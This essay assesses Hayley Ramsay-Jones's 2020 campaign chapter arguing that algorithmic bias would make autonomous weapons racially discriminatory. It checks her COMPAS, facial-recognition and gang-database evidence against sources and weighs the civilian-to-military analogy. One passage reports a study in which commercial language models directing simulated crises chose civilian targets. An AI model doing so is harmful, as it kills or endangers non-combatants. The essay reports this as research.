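# Hayley Ramsay-Jones's paper on intersectionality, racism and autonomous weapons

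## What does the paper argue?

"Intersectionality and Racism" is a five-page chapter about racial discrimination and autonomous weapons. Hayley Ramsay-Jones wrote it for the February 2020 edition of Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for people who lobby governments to ban such weapons. She argues that police forces, courts and companies already sort people with software, much of which works against people of colour. She concludes that weapons running similar software would deepen racial inequality, including in whom they kill.

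An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Campaigners also call it a "fully autonomous weapon" or "killer robot". According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it picks its targets by processing sensor data. It therefore needs a target profile, which is the set of sensed or recorded characteristics that the weapon treats as signs of a target. A tank's profile might be its heat and outline, and a person's might be their face.

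Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an algorithm treats groups of people, arising from its data, design or use. In *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, a report she wrote as the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism, Achiume (2020) lists several causes. Data may leave out a group, historical records may preserve past discrimination, and a criterion that looks harmless, and is even relevant to the task, may stand in for race.

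### The Campaign and its handbook

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ("the Campaign"), now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other groups founded it in October 2012. In 2020 it sought a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies had them. By then, 30 states had called for a ban.

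States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular types of weapon. Since 2017 they have done so mainly in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Both work by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2025) says military powers, most notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, have used this rule to block treaty negotiations.

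That deadlock explains why the Campaign wanted a handbook. Mary Wareham, its coordinator at the time, wrote in the kit's introduction that governments never act without pressure from civil society. The kit therefore has nearly twice as many pages on methods, such as working with parliamentarians and running social media accounts, as on the issues. SGI's *Intersectionality and Racism*, a web page introducing the kit, describes its readers as new and existing campaigners. A chapter on racism gave those readers another reason to oppose the weapons, one that might interest people who had never followed arms control. Ray Acheson, who wrote the preceding chapter on gender, hoped to reach new audiences in the same way.

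Ramsay-Jones was then the director of the Geneva UN affairs office of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation. The office works on human rights education, climate justice and disarmament. She had helped the Campaign analyse how autonomous weapons would perpetuate inequality, with particular attention to algorithmic bias and facial recognition. In an interview for Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, she calls her office's approach to disarmament "race-sensitive" and intersectional. In practice this often means pointing out which groups suffer most from a weapon. It also means telling fellow activists that their own organisations can be oppressive, a concern that shapes the end of the chapter more than a reader might expect from the first few pages.

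Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, prepared the *Campaigner's Kit* in March 2019 and updated it in February 2020, adding Ramsay-Jones's chapter. The original kit (Hunt, 2019) had four chapters on issues: legal arguments, global security, human control, and gender and bias. It had no chapter on race, and Ramsay-Jones was not among its authors. Stop Killer Robots posted her chapter as a separate PDF in September 2021, keeping the kit's text, endnotes and page numbers. The argument in the 2021 PDF therefore dates from early 2020, and most of its evidence on AI dates from 2016 to 2018.

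### From biased software to biased weapons

Ramsay-Jones opens with intersectionality, the idea from Black feminism that forms of oppression such as racism, sexism and ableism (discrimination against disabled people) work in combination and need to be analysed together. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later gave the example, on its web page about race, of Black women, who face a distinct discrimination that combines racism and sexism. Ramsay-Jones accepts that studying one identity at a time is also useful, provided the analyst remembers that a person can suffer several kinds of oppression. She needs this sensible concession because most of the rest of the paper concerns race.

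Without its examples, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI is not neutral. Racism enters at every stage, from design to regulation.

2. White men develop most Western technology, often with biased data, and it works best for them.

3. Records of past policing steer new policing, which produces more records of the same kind.

4. Software can repeat a biased judgement across far more cases than a police officer could.

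5. People of colour tend to bear the harms of a new technology without sharing its benefits.

6. Nobody can explain the decisions of an opaque system, so nobody answers for them.

Conclusion: armed systems of this kind would entrench racial hierarchy and kill some groups more than others.

Ramsay-Jones begins with evidence from the way companies and courts score people. She writes that companies sort people into categories that often count against people of colour who want a mortgage, insurance or a job, and that courts do something similar with bail and sentencing. Her example is a 2016 study by the news organisation ProPublica of software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica looked at the scores of 7,000 people and found that African-Americans fared worse than white offenders of the same age, gender and criminal record.

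Ramsay-Jones moves immediately to weapons, still on the first page of text. "When we apply biased A.I. to killer robots", she writes, we can see that some groups will be vastly more vulnerable than others. She takes for granted that a weapon's software would have the faults of a court's, and gives no separate reason to think so. Every algorithm she discusses is civilian, so her conclusion depends entirely on the two settings being alike.

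Ramsay-Jones argues that people of colour are scarce in science and engineering, so white men build most Western technology and it serves them best. For facial recognition, she cites Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT who tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender. She reports error rates above 19% for darker-skinned people and of 34.4% for dark-skinned women. She also cites a report by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch on the London police, whose system, she writes, misidentified more than 98% of the people at a carnival of Caribbean culture. She misreads that figure, which is the share of the system's alerts that were wrong.

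The error rates support Ramsay-Jones's claim that the software worked worse for some people. They give less support to her explanation, because a diverse team using the same unbalanced photographs might well have produced the same errors. She mentions biased training data, but as a problem that companies know about and sell their products despite.

Ramsay-Jones next discusses what she calls historical or latent bias, where software learns from whatever occurred most often before. In 2016, for example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" brought up mainly black women, while "professional hairstyles" brought up mostly white women. A more serious example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime statistics to mark an area as high in crime. The police then send more officers there and patrol more aggressively. Crime happens everywhere, but officers make more arrests where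 there are more officers, and those arrests lead to more local people being flagged as persons of interest. The new records then appear to confirm the forecast. Ramsay-Jones calls this confirmation bias, a term from psychology for favouring evidence that fits a prior belief, though computer scientists would more often call it a feedback loop. It is the best-explained mechanism in the chapter, and it can occur without a racist programmer if the police already watched an area too closely.

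Ramsay-Jones links predictive policing to the growth of gang databases. People of colour made up 99% of New York's database. Auditors in California found 42 infants under the age of one in the state's CalGang database, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being gang members. In London, 78% of the almost 4,000 people in the police's Gangs Matrix were black, compared with 27% of those the police identified as responsible for violent offences. People can be added to such databases without being suspected of a crime or knowing that they are listed. She says being listed can lead to closer surveillance, higher bail, heavier charges, more aggression from officers and, for immigrants, deportation.

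She then argues that putting the prejudice of a few police officers into software could cause an unprecedented increase in discriminatory cases. This is the closest she comes to explaining why automation would be worse than the human discrimination it copies. The point applies fairly easily to weapons, since one program could run on thousands of them. Her argument depends on the assumption that the software is at least about as biased as the officers it replaces. She does not consider whether a designer could measure and reduce a program's bias more easily than a police force could retrain its staff.

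Ramsay-Jones gives the historical example of J. Marion Sims, a nineteenth-century American doctor often called the father of gynaecology. Sims performed painful experiments on enslaved black women. His work helped to reduce maternal deaths, but Ramsay-Jones notes that black women in the United States now die in connection with childbirth at three times the rate of white women. She infers that communities of colour often suffer the consequences of a new technology without getting its benefits, which worries her most when the technology is a weapon.

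One case from the history of medicine cannot establish a general rule about technology. But this part of Ramsay-Jones's argument, which concerns who builds weapons and who they are used against, would still apply if engineers resolved her objection about error rates by building a weapon that recognised every face equally well.

The paper's last argument is about accountability. As AI systems grow more sophisticated, even their creators struggle to explain how a system reached a conclusion. This "black box problem" makes discrimination harder to prove and leaves it unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commanding officer or the machine should answer for an unlawful killing. Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen explain the legal side in the kit's chapter on law. A commander, for instance, is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he or she knew or should have known of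 it and failed to act, a test poorly suited to the unforeseeable actions of a machine. Ramsay-Jones adds that in many countries families already find it very hard to get justice when police or soldiers unlawfully kill a person of colour, and she argues that a killer robot would take away some of the little accountability there is.

Ramsay-Jones's conclusion about autonomous weapons goes beyond misidentified targets. She writes that systemic racism keeps taking new forms, and she regards weapons that rely on data and algorithms as a continuation of colonial violence. Automating violence could both produce biased killings and widen the gap in power between racial groups.

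### What she asks for

Ramsay-Jones ends her chapter of the campaign handbook with advice to campaigners rather than a call for a ban. She asks them to apply an "intersectional racial critique" to killer robots while also dealing with racism and the lack of representation in their own organisations. She wants them to identify who holds power and privilege there, notice whose voice is missing, and confront people who misuse power or take up too much space. She suggests that only then can a movement represent people of all cultures and communities. Early in the chapter, she lays the groundwork for this advice by writing that a lack of diversity threatens a movement's legitimacy.

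The chapter doesn't mention a treaty, a prohibition or the CCW. People who know the text only second-hand could also easily miss its demands about organisations. The summary on the Campaign's web page for the separate PDF, Stop Killer Robots' *Intersectionality and Racism*, consists of Ramsay-Jones's definition of intersectionality and her sentence about applying biased AI to killer robots.

In January 2020, Ramsay-Jones sent a related text, "Racism and Fully Autonomous Weapons", to Achiume. Achiume was preparing a report for the UN Human Rights Council and had invited submissions on the threats that big data, machine learning and AI pose to racial equality. Ramsay-Jones says more about law in this submission than in the paper, and she ends it by pointing to calls for a treaty prohibiting the weapons.

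The two texts probably differ because they had different readers. The submission went to a Special Rapporteur, who reports to the states that make treaties. The paper was for campaigners who already wanted a treaty, and colleagues had made the legal case a few pages earlier, so Ramsay-Jones could use her last paragraphs to discuss the campaigners' own conduct. The submission is the better text to cite for the claim that racism is a reason to negotiate a prohibition.

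### How much it covers

In this chapter, Ramsay-Jones endorses intersectionality more than she applies it as a method from case to case. She discusses race in the most detail. She covers sexism mainly through Buolamwini's study, the only place where she compares error rates by race and gender together. The hairstyle search and the history of Sims also involve Black women, but she doesn't use them to separate the effects of race and gender or to show how the two combine. She mentions ableism once, in the opening definition, and doesn't discuss how a sensor might read a wheelchair, a prosthetic limb or an unusual gait. She says little more about class.

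Ramsay-Jones also does not discuss target profiles as such. The closest she comes is a phrase about weapons that "target, injure and kill based on data-inputs and pre-programmed algorithms". She does not specify what the inputs would be, or whether a weapon would look for faces, vehicles or radio signals. Others in the same debate had begun to ask these questions. Three months before the kit's update, the British organisation Article 36 had linked the growing concern about algorithmic bias to the narrower problem of weapons that target people. In *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36 argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons from targeting people at all, but warned that this alone would not be enough.

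The gang databases are the closest thing in Ramsay-Jones's paper to a target profile, though she does not make the comparison herself. Each one lists people as dangerous, though some entries are not based on any crime, and armed officers use it to decide whom to watch.

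## Do its sources support its claims?

Ramsay-Jones copies most of her numbers accurately or nearly so. Her more serious mistakes are about what the numbers measure, and they weaken her argument most in the paragraphs on face recognition and London's gang list.

### The COMPAS risk score

ProPublica's study concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters explain that they obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and they treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

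Ramsay-Jones writes that African-Americans received a "45% higher risk reoffending score" than comparable white offenders. ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, gender, criminal record and later reoffending. In the published regression, a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and does not reoffend has about an 18% chance of a medium or high COMPAS score. For an otherwise identical black man, the chance is about 26%, which is 45% more. The relative gap is smaller for people whom COMPAS usually rates as risky. For men under 25 with three earlier offences, the chance is about 64% if they are white and 74% if they are black. Her wording is wrong, but her point still holds, because similar people got different scores depending on their race.

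Another result from the same study would have supported her claim better. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had given a medium or high risk score to 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who were arrested again, it had given a low score to 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones. So the program more often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones.

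Ramsay-Jones also leaves out Northpointe's reply that a score was fair if it meant the same thing for everyone. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they were measuring different things.

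The two standards conflict whenever one group has a higher base rate, meaning a larger share of people who reoffend. In this data the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that connects the quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, which Northpointe wanted to be equal across groups. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the equation gives false positive rates of about 45% and 28%. Adjusting the tool to equalise those two rates would make the PPV or the FNR unequal.

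Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores in general. They wanted a score of, say, 60% to mean a 60% chance of reoffending in each group. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. These conditions can all hold only if the predictions are perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also covers a human judge's estimates. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that Northpointe built its software badly, or that a person would have done better.

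Risk scores can be unjust even when high scores are equally reliable for everyone. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and she shows that unequal false positive rates lead to harsher treatment of one group when a high score brings a stricter penalty. Equal reliability doesn't help a defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong prediction.

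The base rates also count arrests rather than crimes, which favours Ramsay-Jones's argument. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, black defendants will appear to reoffend more, and some of the program's apparently correct predictions will be predictions of police behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this argument in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, after reanalysing the data with causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race from the effects of factors correlated with it. They find racial bias in the records and more in the predictions of common statistical models. They also argue that correcting for this bias need not reduce accuracy, if accuracy means predicting crime rather than arrest.

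Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's finding of amplification is close to what Ramsay-Jones claimed in 2020, but it is better supported for the models they tested than for COMPAS. They call the Broward County records COMPAS's training data, but Northpointe was already publishing tests of COMPAS in 2009, so it can't originally have built the program from records of people arrested in 2013 and 2014.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found another flaw in the data. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the file and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the PPVs of 63% and 59% are too high. The error does not affect the false positive rates, which show the best-known racial disparity, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend.

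None of these studies shows what happened to defendants once judges had the scores. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Judges became much less likely to lock up people with low scores and much more likely to lock up people with high ones. Confinement fell for both black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. The fall for black defendants is some evidence against Ramsay-Jones's claim that communities of colour are "often deprived of their benefits", while the wider gap supports her claim that software can deepen inequality.

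COMPAS is still in use. In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft evaluation for a jail in New Mexico, Severson (2026) says that hundreds of jurisdictions use it. The jail uses it to decide how securely to house people. Severson tests how well it predicts misconduct there and breaks the results down by age and sex, but not by race. He also notes that the scale for violent reoffending has only five inputs, but their weights are a trade secret. Ramsay-Jones attributes the "black box problem" to the growing sophistication of AI, but COMPAS, her main example, is a much simpler program that is opaque because a company keeps the weights secret.

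### Faces and crowds

For facial recognition, Ramsay-Jones relies on *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), though she names only Joy Buolamwini and not her co-author, Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested three commercial gender classifiers. IBM's had the worst result, with an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Ramsay-Jones gives the difference between those two numbers, 34.4%, as the error rate for dark-skinned women. Her "over 19%" for darker-skinned people looks like the same mistake, because IBM's error rates for darker and lighter faces were 22.4% and 3.2%, a difference of 19.2 points. Both mistakes slightly understate the error rates, so they don't weaken her argument.

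It matters more that she treats the study as evidence about face recognition. NIST, the US standards agency that tests such software, separates face recognition, which identifies the person in an image, from face analysis, which estimates attributes such as the person's age. *Gender Shades* tested face analysis by measuring how often programs got a person's gender wrong, so it can't show how often police software would mistake one person for another.

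Ramsay-Jones could have cited better evidence. Two months before the Campaign updated its kit, NIST (2019) published a large study of how face recognition algorithms perform across demographic groups. The rate of false positives, where the software matches photos of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It tended to be higher for women than for men, and higher for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. The rate of false negatives, where the software fails to match two photos of the same person, usually differed much less. So Ramsay-Jones was right that many recognition systems worked worse for people of colour, although her source did not show it.

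In the NIST study, some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This fits her view that technology works best for the people who make it. It fits equally well with the view that training photographs cause the differences in error rates, since a Chinese company is likely to have more Chinese faces in its data. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same kind of imbalance in two photo collections that researchers used as benchmarks, where 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects had lighter skin.

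Recognition has improved since then, but unevenly. NIST had already found in its 2019 study that some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large set of photos had similar false positive rates across groups. In a recent presentation, NIST showed large falls in false rejections for one American company's algorithms between 2017 and 2026, and warned that customers might keep using old versions. NIST was still tracking differences by age, sex and race in both kinds of error when it last updated its running comparison, *FRTE Demographics*, in March 2025. An error rate from 2018 can't be taken as a fact about face recognition today. A buyer would need the results for the version on sale, at the setting the police intend to use.

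The 98% figure for the carnival is the worst mistake in the chapter, because Ramsay-Jones treats a share of the system's alerts as a share of the crowd. Such a system compares each passing face with a watchlist and produces no alert for almost everyone. If it scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are on the list, it might flag all ten and wrongly flag one in every 200 of the others, or about 500 people. About 98% of its alerts would then be wrong, but it would have misidentified only 0.5% of the crowd.

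That is still a serious failing, because police might stop 500 innocent people to find ten. But any search for a few people in a large crowd has this problem, and Ramsay-Jones gives the figure without comparing ethnic groups. A system with the same error rates for every ethnic group could have produced it. The figure's racial significance comes from the police's decision to try out the technology at a celebration of Caribbean culture, a point she could have made without the statistic.

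### Gang lists and predictive policing

Ramsay-Jones's figures for gang databases show who is on the lists. She says these databases combine racial profiling with "discriminatory A.I.", but she identifies no algorithm that chose the names. The figures are therefore better evidence about the records that software might learn from than about the software itself.

The New York figure has a good source. In the endnotes to the text Stop Killer Robots published, Ramsay-Jones quotes the police department's chief of detectives, who gave the 99% figure for a list of roughly 17,200 people and said that 65% were African-American. The quotation comes from an August 2018 news report. But the percentages don't prove that the list is biased without something to compare them with, such as the make-up of the city's gangs. She offers no comparison for New York or for California, where she says that 90% of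 the 90,000 people listed were men of colour.

Ramsay-Jones takes the example of the 42 Californian infants from a 2016 news report of a state audit. At least 28 were recorded as admitting to belonging to a gang, which no one-year-old can do, and nobody had removed these false entries. This is evidence of careless record-keeping, which would be alarming whatever the children's race.

She provides a benchmark only for London, and it differs between her two texts. In the chapter, she writes that 27% of those responsible for "violent offenses" were black. In her submission to the UN a month earlier, she gave the same figure for "serious youth violence". These are different groups, and the second is the more sensible comparison for a list of suspected gang members. She gives no endnote for any of the London figures, so a reader of the chapter cannot tell which version is right. A campaigner would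 need to check the police statistics before using the comparison.

The gap is wide with either wording. Of about 4,000 people on the list, 78% is roughly 3,100, whereas 27% would be fewer than 1,100. The 27% figure comes from the police, so over-policing of black Londoners would tend to make it too high, and the real disparity would then be even larger.

Ramsay-Jones's account of predictive policing is sound, though limited. Ashwini K.P. (2024), Achiume's successor as Special Rapporteur, describes the same feedback loop in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*.

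Whether the loop makes the disparity grow depends on how the police use the forecast. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded offences in one and 40 in the other, and officers record crime in proportion to the number of patrols. If the police divide ten patrols in line with the records, six go to the first district and four to the second, and the next year's records are again 60 and 40. The disparity persists and appears to be confirmed, but it does not grow. If the police instead send all ten patrols to whichever district ranks higher, the second district disappears from the records. Crimes reported by residents would soften this effect, because the police learn of them without a patrol. Ramsay-Jones is right that "the cycle continues", but her claim that AI amplifies discrimination depends on a further assumption, such as a rule that concentrates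 officers in the highest-ranked districts.

A more basic doubt is whether these programs predict crime at all. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America*, an overview of AI in the justice system, reports that one product, Geolitica, had a success rate below 1% in Plainfield, New Jersey. That figure does not measure racial bias. But officers can still be sent to the same streets every night on the basis of forecasts that almost never come true, and residents there would then face extra policing with little reduction in crime.

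The image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" is the weakest of her examples of biased data. Her source is a tweet by the student who ran the search. Image search engines match words with nearby pictures, so an article criticising employers who call black women's hair unprofessional could contribute to the result. The example shows little more than that software picks up associations without understanding them.

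### The endnotes

The only academic study of an AI system in the chapter's 17 endnotes is *Gender Shades*. Four endnotes give only an organisation's or author's home page. One of these is for a direct quotation from the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, so a reader would have to search the whole website to find it. Another, on who would answer for an unlawful killing, cites the Campaign's own home page, although the same handbook has a chapter on that subject. The endnote on confirmation bias cites a dictionary-style entry on a science news site. The figure for maternal deaths among black women has no endnote of its own.

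The most important gap in the paper's sourcing is for its claim that biased AI could multiply discrimination "to an unprecedented scale". Ramsay-Jones cites only the home page of Privacy International, a campaigning organisation. Studies by Bahl and colleagues and by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have since supplied better evidence, though neither found an increase close to the scale she feared. A campaigner making the claim today should cite them instead.

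## Does bias in civilian AI show that autonomous weapons would be biased?

Bias in civilian AI shows that software can discriminate without anyone intending it, but does not by itself show that autonomous weapons would. Ramsay-Jones argues by analogy from courts, police forces and companies, so even if every figure in her chapter were correct, the figures would not be direct evidence about weapons. Whether a particular weapon would discriminate depends on what it attacks and how it picks its targets.

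### What the analogy needs

Biased software would lead a weapon to attack more innocent people from one group than from another if:

1. The weapon attacks people, not only objects such as missiles or tanks.

2. It picks them out with a classifier that learned from data, or with a target profile that its designers wrote.

3. The classifier or profile tracks membership of the group, if only indirectly.

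4. Its mistakes lead it to attack the wrong people rather than to miss the right ones.

Ramsay-Jones does not state these premises. Any autonomous weapon aimed at people has a target profile, and the risk of racial bias depends on what that profile contains. A weapon that fired at every warm object of human size would be indiscriminate, but it would have little opportunity to pick up a racial bias. A weapon that compared faces with a watchlist, or looked for behaviour that analysts associate with militants, could pick one up much more easily.

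The danger to a group also depends on the kind of mistake the software makes, though Ramsay-Jones writes as if software that works worse for a group always puts that group in more danger. If a weapon uses facial recognition to target particular people, a stranger wrongly matched to its list may die, while someone on the list whom it fails to recognise survives. NIST's tests give her argument some support, because wrong matches varied between groups far more than missed matches did.

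Missed detections can also lead to deaths when software is used to look for civilians near a target. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system trained on too few images of people in wheelchairs. The system might fail to detect them, and a commander relying on it would then underestimate the harm an attack would do.

There are good reasons to expect autonomous weapons to have the same kinds of bias as civilian AI. Bode (2024), a researcher on war at the University of Southern Denmark, points out that civilian technology companies increasingly work with armed forces and that military AI uses the same techniques, such as machine learning. Military data may also be narrower, perhaps covering a single conflict, which could make bias worse. These reasons don't show how large the biases would be.

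Katherine Chandler acknowledged the gap more openly than Ramsay-Jones. In *AI is Often Biased*, written for The Global Observatory in 2021, she said that there was less research on military AI and that she was extrapolating from civilian systems. She cited a review of 133 biased AI systems, 44.2% of which showed gender bias and 25.7% both gender and racial bias. The review included only biased systems, so its percentages don't measure how likely a new system is to be biased.

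### An invented example

Suppose a weapon scans 10,000 civilians in each of two groups, A and B. Its false-target rate, meaning the share of civilians it wrongly selects for attack, is 0.1% for group A and 0.5% for group B. These numbers are invented. The weapon would wrongly select 10 people from group A and 50 from group B. A tester who looked only at the overall rate of 0.3% would miss the difference between the groups.

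Engineers could equalise the rates in several ways. If they lowered group B's rate to 0.1%, the weapon would wrongly select 10 people from each group, sparing 40. If they set both rates at 0.3%, it would wrongly select 30 from each, which keeps the total at 60 but moves 20 wrongful selections from group B to group A. If they raised group A's rate to 0.5%, it would wrongly select 40 more people from group A without sparing anyone in group B. If fighters made up a larger share of one group, equal error rates would also leave the weapon's selections less reliable for the other, which is the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute.

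Equal rates also leave out where an army uses the weapon. The expected number of wrongful selections is:

people scanned × false-target rate

Suppose the engineers achieve an error rate of 0.1% for both groups, and the army then flies the weapon only over group B. If it scans 10,000 people, it wrongly selects about 10. If it scans the same people on ten days, and each day's errors are independent, it makes about 100 wrongful selections. Anyone testing the software would find no bias because the error rates are equal, but everyone wrongly selected would be from group B.

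### How others filled the gap

Several writers have described links between bias and targeting that Ramsay-Jones left out. Ray Acheson, in the chapter before hers in Hunt's kit, describes a proxy that armed forces already use. Attackers often target civilian men, or count them as militants afterwards, only because they are men of a certain age. They use sex and age as a proxy for being a militant, which no sensor can observe directly, and they need not be hostile to men to do so.

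This explains better than anything in Ramsay-Jones's chapter how prejudice could enter a target profile, and it is also a better illustration of intersectionality. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) cites the assumption that men of a certain age in a specific location are lawful targets. Women in that location and men elsewhere would be safer from such a profile, so the danger comes from the combination of sex, age and place. Race or religion could enter the profile in the same way without appearing in the code.

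Bruun and Bo give two more examples. A designer might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter, although migrant workers commonly use them. A classifier might learn that groups of armed men are targets, in a region where men carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. Neither rule uses ethnicity as a criterion, but both would disproportionately affect particular communities.

Ramsay-Jones mentions disability once, but Díaz Figueroa and colleagues (2022) discuss it in detail in *The risks of autonomous weapons*. They argue that the weapons would disproportionately harm people with disabilities because of the combined effects of biased AI, biased soldiers and police officers, poor access to justice and aid during war, and exclusion from the debate about the weapons. They report hearing from people who could not open a bank account because a machine could not take their fingerprints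 or other biometric data. Human Rights Watch suggests that a similar failure in a weapon could be fatal, for instance if it mistook a shiny cane for a gun or ordered a deaf person to identify themselves aloud.

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, is more concerned with who the victims would be. In an essay on the website of Chatham House, a British policy institute, he cites the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination. The committee called racial bias in the use of lethal force systemic, rather than the work of a few bad officers. Chengeta expects states to use autonomous weapons in policing and counterterrorism, where people of colour and civilians in the Muslim world would suffer most. He also asks who would be attacked in the "unintended engagements" that the United States writes of reducing.

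Chengeta's argument works even if the software treats everyone equally, as in the example of the weapon flown over only one group. But it depends on predicting where states will use the weapons, and that prediction may not hold everywhere. Armies have also tried out AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where race is not the main divide.

He also makes Ramsay-Jones's point about accountability more specific. After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, people could see who had done it and argue about why. If a machine had killed him, officials could have called it a technical error, and even establishing that racism was involved would have been hard.

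Bode and Bhila explain why better engineering might not be enough. They divide algorithmic bias into three types. Preexisting bias comes from society, as when someone labels data on the assumption that devout Muslims are extremists. Technical bias comes from how the system works. For example, a classifier may recognise rare cases less reliably because its training data contains fewer of them. Emergent bias develops in use, for example through a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. An engineer can add more examples of a rare case, but more data would not remove the assumption about devout Muslims, because it is a judgement about who is dangerous.

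Their main subject is decision-support software, which recommends targets to a person. Some of their concerns, such as users trusting a recommendation too readily, would take a different form in a weapon that needs no approval and would act on its own mistakes immediately.

### Research on military systems

There is very little direct evidence. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility rather than a military reality. Simpler autonomous weapons exist, but none of the research below gives error rates by race, sex or disability for a weapon in service.

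The most thorough study is SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which Bruun and Bo's article summarises. The researchers reviewed literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop with 15 people in February 2025 to discuss hypothetical cases. One case was a drone that attacks people but spares anyone who raises both arms. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and that data on surrender is scarce because it happens rarely. The researchers gathered informed judgements about how a weapon could go wrong, but did not measure how often this happens.

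In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three commercial language models, rather than a weapon, by having them direct countries through 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. This is evidence that such models can pick unlawful targets, but it does not show that they would pick them by race. Drinkall varied the region to look for regional bias, but region is a crude proxy for race. Armies may also adapt such models before using them.

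Policing is a closer comparison in some respects. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,800 outputs from 11 language models and found systematic bias when an incident's severity was ambiguous. The bias largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by gender and race. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin and race bias was stronger in English, so a test in one language could miss a problem in another.

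If weapons behaved similarly, bias would matter most where a target's status is hardest to judge, such as when fighters wear no uniform. But the result does not show that weapons would behave this way, because deciding how urgently to send a patrol is a very different task from identifying a combatant.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), however, reports a test of YOLO11, a program that detects people in images. Its recall, the share of people present that it found, differed little between demographic groups and was higher for darker skin. This counts against Chandler's worry that an AI system might not recognise a woman of colour as human. Higher recall protects people when a program is looking for bystanders, but it puts them at greater risk of attack when the program is looking for targets.

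### Objections and replies

Engineers can measure bias in software far more easily than in people. They can test a program on the same scene thousands of times, changing only a person's skin colour or clothes, and compare the results. No army could test its soldiers this way. If the program proves biased, engineers can retrain it or refuse to field it.

SIPRI recommends testing of this kind, but considers it impossible to remove bias completely. Designers need data from the place where an army will use the weapon, which may mean more surveillance of the people who live there. The population also changes during a war, when the share of people with disabilities may rise from around 16% to as much as 30%. To be 95% confident that a system would mistake fewer than 0.1% of civilians with disabilities for targets, testers would need to test the system on about 3,000 representative members of that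 group and find no errors. They would need as many again for each combination of sex, age and dress they wanted to check.

More data does not always help, either. Human Rights Watch describes a test of an AI model that a weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would go forwards. With more data, it became more confident in that mistake. The objection still defeats any claim that autonomous weapons must be racially biased, but it cannot show that armies would do the necessary work or let outsiders check it.

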